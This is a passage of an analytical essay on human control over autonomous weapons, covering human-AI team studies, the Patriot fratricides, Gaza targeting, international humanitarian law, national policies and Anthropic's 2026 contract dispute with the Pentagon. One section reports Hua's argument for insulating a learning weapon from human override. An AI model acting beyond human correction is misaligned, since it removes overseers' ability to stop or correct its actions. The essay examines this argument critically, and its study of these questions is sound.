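Human approval is harder to defend because a person and a machine together do not reliably do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer does when approving a proposed target.

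Much depended on who was better at the task to begin with. Where humans did better alone, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the humans. Where the AI did better alone, adding a human produced a loss of 0.54. One experiment in the analysis found both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

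Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If they are right, human approval improves accuracy least on the tasks that machines do best, which are also the tasks that armed forces have most reason to automate.

The same pattern appears with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. Combinations of humans and AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combinations scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI. These numbers are provisional because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results in both analyses varied widely between experiments, and an average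 over such different tasks cannot predict how a particular weapon crew will perform.

### Too little time and too many machines

Even a well-trained supervisor may have no time to use good judgement. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile as three to four minutes and that of the Al Hussein as six to seven. A defending crew has less time than that, because the radar must first detect the missile and the software must classify it. According to the slides, a missed missile could kill thousands, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. The short time and the difference in potential deaths give a crew strong reasons to let the machine fire.

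The number of machines creates a separate problem. If each machine needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, one person can supervise at most ten, and only by working without a pause on machines that need attention one after another. In the radar case, two of the ten munitions may detect signals at the same moment. If the operator has time to examine only one, either the other strike goes ahead unexamined or the chance to strike passes.

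Armed forces are using software to process more targets with fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to help identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the same system to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These figures do not show how carefully anyone checked a target, and the software may have replaced clerical work that never involved judgement. But if the number of targets rises while the staff shrinks, people have less time to consider each target.

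### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking them for enemy missiles. The shootdowns killed Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, MIT Technology Review, 2005). American Patriot units fired in eleven engagements during the campaign, and in the other nine they intercepted ballistic missiles.

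Patriot's crews could override the system, but they were badly prepared to do so. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, described it as automated with a "man-in-the-loop" who could intervene, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. In 2004 the chief of air defence artillery, Michael Vane, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

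Other mistakes came before the encounter. Energy Daily reports that the Royal Air Force's inquiry found the battery lacked the codes to receive one of the Tornado's identification signals. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were also generic, and nobody had adapted them to a war in which Iraqi aircraft were not flying and an attack with such missiles was unlikely.

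A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. According to SpaceNews, the panel also blamed poor identification systems and a failure to combine data from different sensors. The think tank CNAS (2017) likewise describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. A larger role for operators would have helped only if they had known something the software did not. An operator without the codes could easily see the same false missile on the screen. However, someone could have loaded the codes and narrowed the criteria before the battery went into action.

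People can also introduce errors by overriding a machine's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Approving targets in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to search for suspected fighters in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

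Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a *Washington Post* report from December 2024, they attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If the officers' account is accurate, any failure of control lay in their approvals, which were close to a formality. If Kahn and colleagues are right, it lay in the most important human decision, the confidence threshold, which commanders set in advance for many targets. A commander who accepts 90 per cent confidence, for example, accepts that up to one identification in ten may be wrong, even if the software's confidence estimates are perfectly accurate. Analysts can catch those errors only if they have enough time, and information that the software has not already used.

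### What improves supervision

Training seems to help when it teaches people how far to trust a particular machine. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. General familiarity with AI helps less reliably, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate amount of familiarity relied on AI most heavily. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so supervisors may need practice on a machine that sometimes fails.

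An interface can keep people involved, as shared steering did in the Delft simulator. The evidence on explaining the AI's output is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans working alone, but this does not show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite research favouring designs that make users verify the output themselves.

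An interface can also narrow a person's choices. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone-monitoring experiment with 274 participants in which software greyed out some of six possible responses to an emergency. A person in that position still makes the final choice, but only from the options the software has left. Removing the software may not restore independent judgement either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

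Reducing the workload should help too. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, though this was partly sensible because they could see less. Another approach is to give people and software separate parts of the task. In the 2026 analysis, this division of labour was associated with better results, but the comparison was exploratory and cannot show that the division caused them. In the radar case, the software could search for signals while a person checked records of civilian radars before launch.

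Some tasks may be done most accurately without human approval. In the hotel-review experiment, giving people the final decision lowered accuracy by four percentage points. For weapons, however, an average error rate is not enough to decide whether to require approval, because approval may also serve accountability and a faulty target profile can repeat one mistake in all ten munitions.

### Controls that do not depend on the last second

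Decisions made before activation avoid many of these limits. They do not require hours of vigilance or a reaction within half a second, and they leave time for a lawyer, an engineer or a second officer to question them. The table compares them with control during the operation.

| Form of control | When people exercise it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Before activation | Civilians or friendly forces enter the area |
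| Time | Before activation | The information goes out of date before the limit expires |
| Type of target | Before activation | The profile also fits harmless objects |
| Number of attacks | Before activation | The first attack may already be a mistake |
| Power to abort | During the operation | The supervisor misses the problem or loses the link |
| Approval of each strike | Often seconds before it | The supervisor trusts the machine too much or cannot check the target |

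If the commander in the radar case had chosen 25 square kilometres instead of 100, and half an hour instead of two hours, the product of area and time would have been one-sixteenth as large. She could also have excluded the roads that weather trucks use, or capped the number of strikes so that someone had to review the first results before more followed. If the munitions enforce such limits reliably, the limits work even when the operator is tired or out of contact.

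Limits set in advance work only if the preparation is good. The Patriot battery's missing codes and generic criteria were failures of preparation, and planners can over-trust a test report as easily as operators can over-trust a screen. Conditions may also change after launch, so the power to abort is still useful when a weapon searches for two hours and operators can still communicate with it.

Approving individual strikes can still give a person real control when targets are few and the person has time and a separate source of information. An operator with a camera image and a minute to study it might have recognised the weather truck, but one who saw only the words "radar match" would have had no other information to check the match against.

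## How much human control the law of armed conflict already requires

No general treaty rule requires a human to control a weapon, though some treaties impose similar requirements for particular weapons. A 1907 convention, for example, required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, as the ICRC notes in its December 2025 position paper. The International Court of Justice found in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a weapon does not need specific authorisation to be lawful. An autonomous weapon is therefore lawful unless a rule prohibits the weapon itself or the way people use it.

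Other duties may still require human control. The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so human beings have to carry out their obligations. A machine can compare signals, but a person must judge whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's process is good enough for that attack. Much of the disagreement is about when that person must make the judgement and how much they must know.

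### The duties in Additional Protocol I

*Distinction* requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the practical steps for applying the other two principles, such as checking what a target is. Additional Protocol I sets out all three. The ICRC finds most of the same duties in customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, such as the United States.

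| Duty | Article | Binding on non-parties? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack indiscriminately | 51(4) | Yes, as custom |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 51(5)(b) | Yes, as custom |
| Take precautions, and cancel an attack that proves unlawful | 57 | Yes, as custom |
| Review new weapons | 36 | Disputed |

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so the definition also covers strikes by defensive weapons. A strike by an autonomous weapon is an act of violence, so the ICRC concludes that every such strike must comply with all the rules on attacks.

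Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The same weapon may be lawful in an empty desert but indiscriminate near a motorway. In an example from the ICRC, activating a weapon set to strike a type of troop carrier is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or does not know what else might trigger it. On this reading, the law requires the user to have knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, which theorists list as an element of control.

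The facts that make a target lawful can change after a weapon is activated. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks and military radars meet this test by their nature. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops meets it only while it is used that way. People's status can change within seconds, since soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are protected. According to the ICRC, states disagree even on the signs of surrender, with some interpreting a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk.

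The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) requires the person launching an attack to compare reasonably foreseeable civilian harm, including indirect harm, with the concrete and direct military advantage, but it gives no formula for doing so. The commander in the radar case cannot make this comparison for a particular strike, because she does not know where it will happen or who will be nearby. The ICRC therefore requires her to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the munitions are active.

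Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the Yugoslavia tribunal called the obligation "high but not absolute" (quoted in Hua 2020, *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*).

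These precautions may require a commander to choose a different weapon. According to the ICRC, she cannot use the machine's speed to excuse a lack of human intervention if another available weapon would have let someone intervene and reduce the harm. The ICRC also infers from the duty to cancel an attack that users should be able to monitor and deactivate an autonomous weapon, or that it should destroy or neutralise itself if they cannot. This inference can be challenged because gunners cannot recall a shell either, but the facts have much more time to change during a two-hour search than during a shell's flight.

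*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) notes that many lawyers consider the Article 36 duty to review new weapons customary law because it follows logically from the ban on using illegal weapons. Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected uses, and the ICRC holds that they must repeat the review if machine learning changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Their approval does not make a particular strike lawful. For example, a commander could learn little from tests in an empty desert about how the weapon would perform in an area with civilian traffic.

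### Counting the wrong strikes

The number of wrong strikes depends heavily on the surroundings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the munitions search an area with 4 military radars and 200 civilian vehicles carrying transmitters, detect 95 per cent of the radars, and mistake 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles for radars. On average, they will make 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 correct strikes and 200 × 0.02 = 4 wrong ones. With only 20 civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.4.

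| | 200 civilian vehicles | 20 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected strikes on radars | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | 4 | 0.4 |
| Civilian vehicles as a share of expected strikes | 51% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one wrong strike | 98% | 33% |

The munitions are equally accurate in both cases. Testers could truthfully report that the munitions ignore 98 per cent of civilian vehicles, yet in the busier area about half of their strikes would hit civilians.

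The commander can reduce the number of civilian vehicles the munitions encounter by limiting the area and duration of the search. Suppose that 40 vehicles are in the area at launch and another 80 enter each hour, which makes 200 over two hours. If she searches a quarter of the area for half an hour, and traffic falls in proportion to the area, the munitions will encounter 10 vehicles at launch and 10 more during the search. The tighter limits work only if the radars are inside the smaller area, so she has to know roughly where they are. Limits on area and time help her meet her legal duties, and to set them well she must do some of the verification that Article 57 requires.

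By the ICRC's test, the search among 200 vehicles would be indiscriminate, because she could expect some of them to trigger strikes. The search among 20 is harder to judge, because a one-in-three chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is serious, but no article states a tolerable error rate. The proportionality rule does not easily settle the question, because it concerns incidental harm, such as the death of a civilian standing near a military radar, whereas a munition that hits the weather truck has struck a civilian object as its target.

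The calculation also leaves out much that a lawyer would need to know:

- Errors may not be independent, as the last row of the table assumes. If the profile matches one common model of weather radar, the munitions may strike every truck that carries it.
- Weather, jamming and enemy deception can make the error rates worse than they were in tests.
- Counting vehicles does not show how many people are in or near them, or what military advantage the radars' destruction would bring.
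- The commander may have another weapon, which could cause more civilian harm or less.

There are also only ten munitions, so in some searches among the 200 vehicles they would run out before the errors did.

### How large is one attack?

The articles regulate "attacks", so what counts as one attack affects how often someone must make a legal judgement and what they may weigh together. If the whole release is one attack, a commander might try to count the damage to the weather truck as incidental to destroying the radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the strike on the truck was an attack on a civilian object alone.

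The ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, mainly because humans must make the legal assessments and activation is their last chance to do so before the machine selects a target by itself. It also cites the 1996 amended mine protocol, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have said that the military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole" rather than for isolated parts of it, and the US military's law of war manual takes a similar position. The ICRC accepts this within limits. In its example, which closely resembles the radar case, loitering weapons strike radars as part of a larger air attack on an enemy's air-defence system. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself but help to disable the whole system, and the commander can count that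 contribution when she assesses the military advantage of each strike. The larger attack must still be a finite event with defined limits. If the strikes are unrelated, she has to assess the advantage of each separately.

Even then, the ICRC says, each strike has to be lawful. Destroying three radars would not make a weather truck a lawful target. This approach is more convincing, because otherwise a commander could keep extending an "attack" until its successes outweighed its mistakes.

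No article sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres for an attack. A two-hour search for the radars of a known air-defence network could plausibly be part of one finite attack, while a month of patrolling for anything that matches a profile could hardly be. For cases in between, lawyers have to argue from the purpose of the operation and the links between its strikes. Future weapons may make the boundaries harder to find. Hua imagines a learning system that continuously revises the wider plan as the battle unfolds. This would save time, which Hua welcomes, but it would also remove the pauses in which a person might reconsider whether to continue.

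### Is existing law enough?

On one reading of the law, the duties above already regulate autonomous weapons adequately, and human control matters only if it improves compliance with them. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, cite the United States as one state that considers the current framework sufficient. They also cite the legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen, who denies that the law requires direct human control over weapons.

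Hua argues that human control can reduce compliance. A learning weapon might one day process far more information than its supervisor and estimate civilian casualties more accurately. The supervisor could not follow its reasoning and might override it just because a correct choice looked strange. In Hua's example, the weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. The supervisor chooses target Y instead because it looks more obviously lawful. The argument works only if striking Y would kill more than ten, although the published text has it killing fewer, apparently by mistake. If Y would kill more, Hua says, the duty of constant care would require people to insulate the weapon from human control, because that duty exists to spare civilians.

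Instead of requiring supervision, Hua would ask whether the weapon's compliance with the law is reasonably predictable, a test proposed by another legal scholar, Alan Schuller. Hua adds that the weapon's programming should make compliance as likely as feasible. Testers should also try the weapon with different operators, since some may trust it too much and others may override it when it is right.

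Experiments give this argument some support. When an AI working alone outperformed a human working alone, adding the human to the AI made the results worse on average. But Hua's example assumes that the weapon estimates casualties better than its supervisor does, and a commander would have to establish that before relying on its estimates. Hua is discussing future weapons and acknowledges that preparing one for every eventuality could require "impossibly" large data sets.

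The ICRC makes a more basic objection, that users cannot direct a weapon at a specific military objective if they cannot understand, predict and explain what it will do. It therefore considers weapons that keep learning after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature. The strength of this objection depends largely on whether a good test record can replace an explanation. Extensive tests might allow a commander to predict how often a weapon errs without knowing why it makes each mistake. But the prediction holds only in conditions similar to the tests, and an enemy has an incentive to create different ones.

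Crootof supports meaningful human control as a principle but wants the existing duties to set a minimum standard for it. She sees some value in the principle's vagueness, because states can agree on an open phrase and work out its meaning through practice, as they have with the ban on weapons that cause "superfluous injury". She worries that a strict definition of control could leave people less safe. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed requiring commanders to have full awareness of the target area and the ability to abort an attack rapidly. Taken literally, this would rule out many ordinary weapons, including projectiles that can't be called back once fired.

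Such a definition might also lead a commander to send a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided munition. The bomber's crew would face more danger, and a less accurate attack might need more force and harm more civilians. Crootof would reject any definition that put control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. This limit is sensible but does not resolve hard cases. Waiting for a person to check a target may protect civilians while exposing soldiers to enemy fire, and the floor does not determine whose safety should come first. The existing duties are also vague, since they depend on words such as "excessive" and "feasible".

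### Must a person judge each attack?

Others believe that the law already requires a human decision on every attack. Roff and Moyes drew this conclusion from Article 57. *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a post published by the European Society of International Law after UN talks in April 2018, adds that people must make these judgements "in real time". It argues that if a weapon selects and strikes targets without human input, the operator's intent is difficult or impossible to establish. It also argues that if the law requires operators to make all targeting decisions, programmers must not build a weapon that can make them.

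The articles do not clearly require real-time judgement. Article 57 specifies who must take precautions, but not how long before impact they must decide. An operator who releases a munition over a known radar site has a clear intention even if the strike comes an hour later. The ICRC agrees that people must judge every attack, but allows them to do so at activation if they account for all reasonably foreseeable changes. That fits the treaty better and is still demanding. The commander probably could not foresee enough about two hours of civilian traffic across 100 square kilometres. The ICRC's approach might therefore prohibit the same release as ESIL's, but because she knew too little at launch rather than because nobody approved the strikes.

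Shany and Shereshevsky assume that machines could comply with the law at least as well as soldiers, and concede that such machines would be hard to call illegal under the existing rules of armed conflict. They still argue for human involvement during the engagement, because the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, and a machine programmed to use all permitted force would have fired. If such machines replaced soldiers, armies might attack every lawful target. For Shany and Shereshevsky, the possibility of holding fire is part of human dignity, for the soldier and for the person targeted, who can still hope to be spared.

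Shany and Shereshevsky look for a legal basis in the principle of humanity and the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". They find more support in human rights law. The Human Rights Committee, a UN body of which Shany was then a member, has said that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life. In battle, the law of armed conflict normally takes priority because it is more specific, but they suggest that human rights law might take priority on concerns that nobody anticipated when states codified the rules of war.

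Both legal routes are uncertain. A weapon can raise difficult questions without being prohibited, and Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that a duty drawn from general principles may have little effect if important states reject it. They cite the ICRC's 2009 guidance, which met such resistance when it tried to derive a duty to use the least harmful means. They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument, and that engineers might weaken it by building restraint into the machines.

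Another problem is that much of ordinary warfare already lacks the moment of choice that Orwell had when he saw the man holding up his trousers. A gunner who shells a position beyond the horizon can't see the people there. The argument is therefore strongest for weapons that replace soldiers who can see the people they might kill.

### The case for new rules

The ICRC believes that the law already limits autonomous weapons strictly, but that states disagree too much about what the limits are. Each state reviews its own weapons, so reviews cannot settle the disagreement. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on area, duration and the number of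 strikes. Users would have to be able to supervise and deactivate these weapons as far as feasible.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed wording for two of these rules, one on weapons that target people and one on objects that are military by nature. It says a treaty should go beyond existing law where necessary. One reason for banning weapons that target people is that they may not recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. If an army used many of them at once, they might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that no one will be left alive. The ICRC also fears that police forces, criminals or terrorists would acquire these weapons.

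Earlier treaties show how general duties can become more precise rules. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, for example by requiring fences and limiting how long mines stay active. Most then decided that this was not enough and banned antipersonnel mines in 1997. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions and meet other conditions, including that each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly set a maximum number of strikes without first deciding what counts as one attack.

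The ICRC describes its proposals as grounded in existing law, and its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons largely restates the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. But excluding autonomous weapons from all places where civilians are present would go beyond that law, which allows attacks that endanger civilians if the expected harm is not excessive and the attacker takes the required precautions.

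In the radar case, this exclusion would stop the search even if only 20 civilian vehicles were present. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would not have saved the weather truck, since the munitions were searching for such objects and misidentified the truck as one. The exclusion's effect on civilians would depend on what the commander did instead. If she ordered a heavy bombardment of the suspected radar sites, more civilians might die. If she had a weapon with a camera and an operator who could identify each radar before striking it, the exclusion could save the truck's crew and still allow her to destroy the radars.

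## Human judgement instead of control: the standards set by armed forces

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The department kept the "human judgment" wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive is an internal instruction, not a treaty or a statute, so it binds the department's own people and the department can rewrite it.

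On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum's stated aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version seems to be the latest public one.

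### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons and distinguishes them from *semi-autonomous* ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed machines.

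Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and if they can't, they must stop or ask an operator for more input. Operators need training and a display they can understand. Most autonomous weapons also have to pass two reviews by senior officials:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
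|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Training, interfaces and doctrine have been shown to allow for it |
| Safety | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets; test plans exist | Tests cover realistic conditions; someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
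| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A substantial change to the software, the targets or the intended surroundings means going through both reviews again.

Some weapons skip the senior reviews, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment;
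- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A battery like the Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for defending bases. Yet the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 happened under human supervision, so the exemption relies on better supervision than those crews had. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need".

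The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, confirmed this to reporters in 2023 and added that the policy does not cover early scientific work. Breaking Defense, which reported his remarks, noted that the most advanced autonomous weapons were still at that stage.

### Judgement before activation

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. If it did, its definition of an autonomous weapon would make no sense, because a weapon that waits for approval of every target is semi-autonomous. The directive requires the weapon's design to allow people to exercise judgement, which they may do when they decide where to send the weapon and for how long.

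Judgement before activation means deciding whether the weapon's likely effects justify releasing it. To decide this, the commander has to know what the weapon can recognise and what else is in the area. Control during operation means being able to see what the weapon is doing and change its behaviour. People can have either without the other. For example, a gunner can judge a shot carefully but cannot recall the shell after firing it.

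The directive does require some control during operation. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But these principles apply to AI, and a munition that compares radar signals with a stored profile may not use AI.

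The word "appropriate" is the weak point. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not clearing up ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association observed that the department had again left the phrase unexplained. The wording is vague for a practical reason, since the right amount of judgement differs between a ship under missile attack and a two-hour search. But it also means that a commander can comply without anyone having set a minimum level of judgement.

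### The radar case under three standards

Suppose the commander in the radar case is American. Her munitions search for a type of target, so they are autonomous and no exemption applies. If she had picked out the radars of one known battery and released the munitions where they were unlikely to detect anything else, she would have been using them much like semi-autonomous weapons. Their developers would still have needed both approvals, because the munitions also have an autonomous mode.

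The senior officials would have had to consider the risk to non-targets, and they needed evidence like the test report on weather radars to do so. If the procurement officer filed it away, the officials approved the munitions on incomplete information. An investigator could also ask whether they had approved the munitions for places with heavy civilian traffic, since commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval. However, a report that the munitions mistake 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for radars might not have stopped the officials from approving them. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it gives no figure.

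The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The policy is close to the American position, although it emphasises what people do, while the American wording emphasises what the design lets them do. The commander was involved because she set the area and the time, but there would be disagreement about whether that was enough for 100 square kilometres of civilian traffic.

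In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China instead listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, which states should prohibit: it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, attacks regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the category is almost empty. Even an anti-personnel mine would fall outside it, because it does not learn. China would call a highly autonomous weapon acceptable if it complies with the law of armed conflict and people can suspend it at any time.

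| Standard | What it demands | Result in the radar case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Room for appropriate judgement, testing and usually two senior reviews | Permissible if the munitions passed review for such an area and the commander used them with appropriate care |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement suited to the context | Limits set beforehand may be enough, but these were wide |
| China | No weapon with all five unacceptable features | Not unacceptable, since the munitions do not learn; not clearly acceptable if the operator lost contact |

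All three could allow the release, and none of them says how large an area or how long a search would be too much.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to hold the department to a stricter limit than the directive sets. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 9 January, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, but Anthropic would not drop its two limits.

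The department has described the limits as much broader. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also barred battlefield management and weapons development. As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. If he is right, the disagreement was about ordinary military software as well as autonomous weapons.

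On 27 February, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In March the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. It ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Anthropic won in San Francisco on 27 August. The first statute concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Judge Rita Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

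On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson denied that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"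 was the kind of risk the statute covers (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The dissent's argument about ordinary language is stronger, since a buyer who knows exactly what a product won't do has not had it secretly manipulated. But the majority was reasonably concerned about a commander who finds out in the middle of an operation that the software won't do a task, which is a problem whatever the supplier's motives.

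The second designation is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

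### Can a supplier's contract set the standard?

The cases concerned procurement law and free speech, and neither court decided whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or how much control people must have over them. A contract can still limit what a customer does with a product, and Anthropic's terms had some effect as long as the department wanted Claude and had agreed to them.

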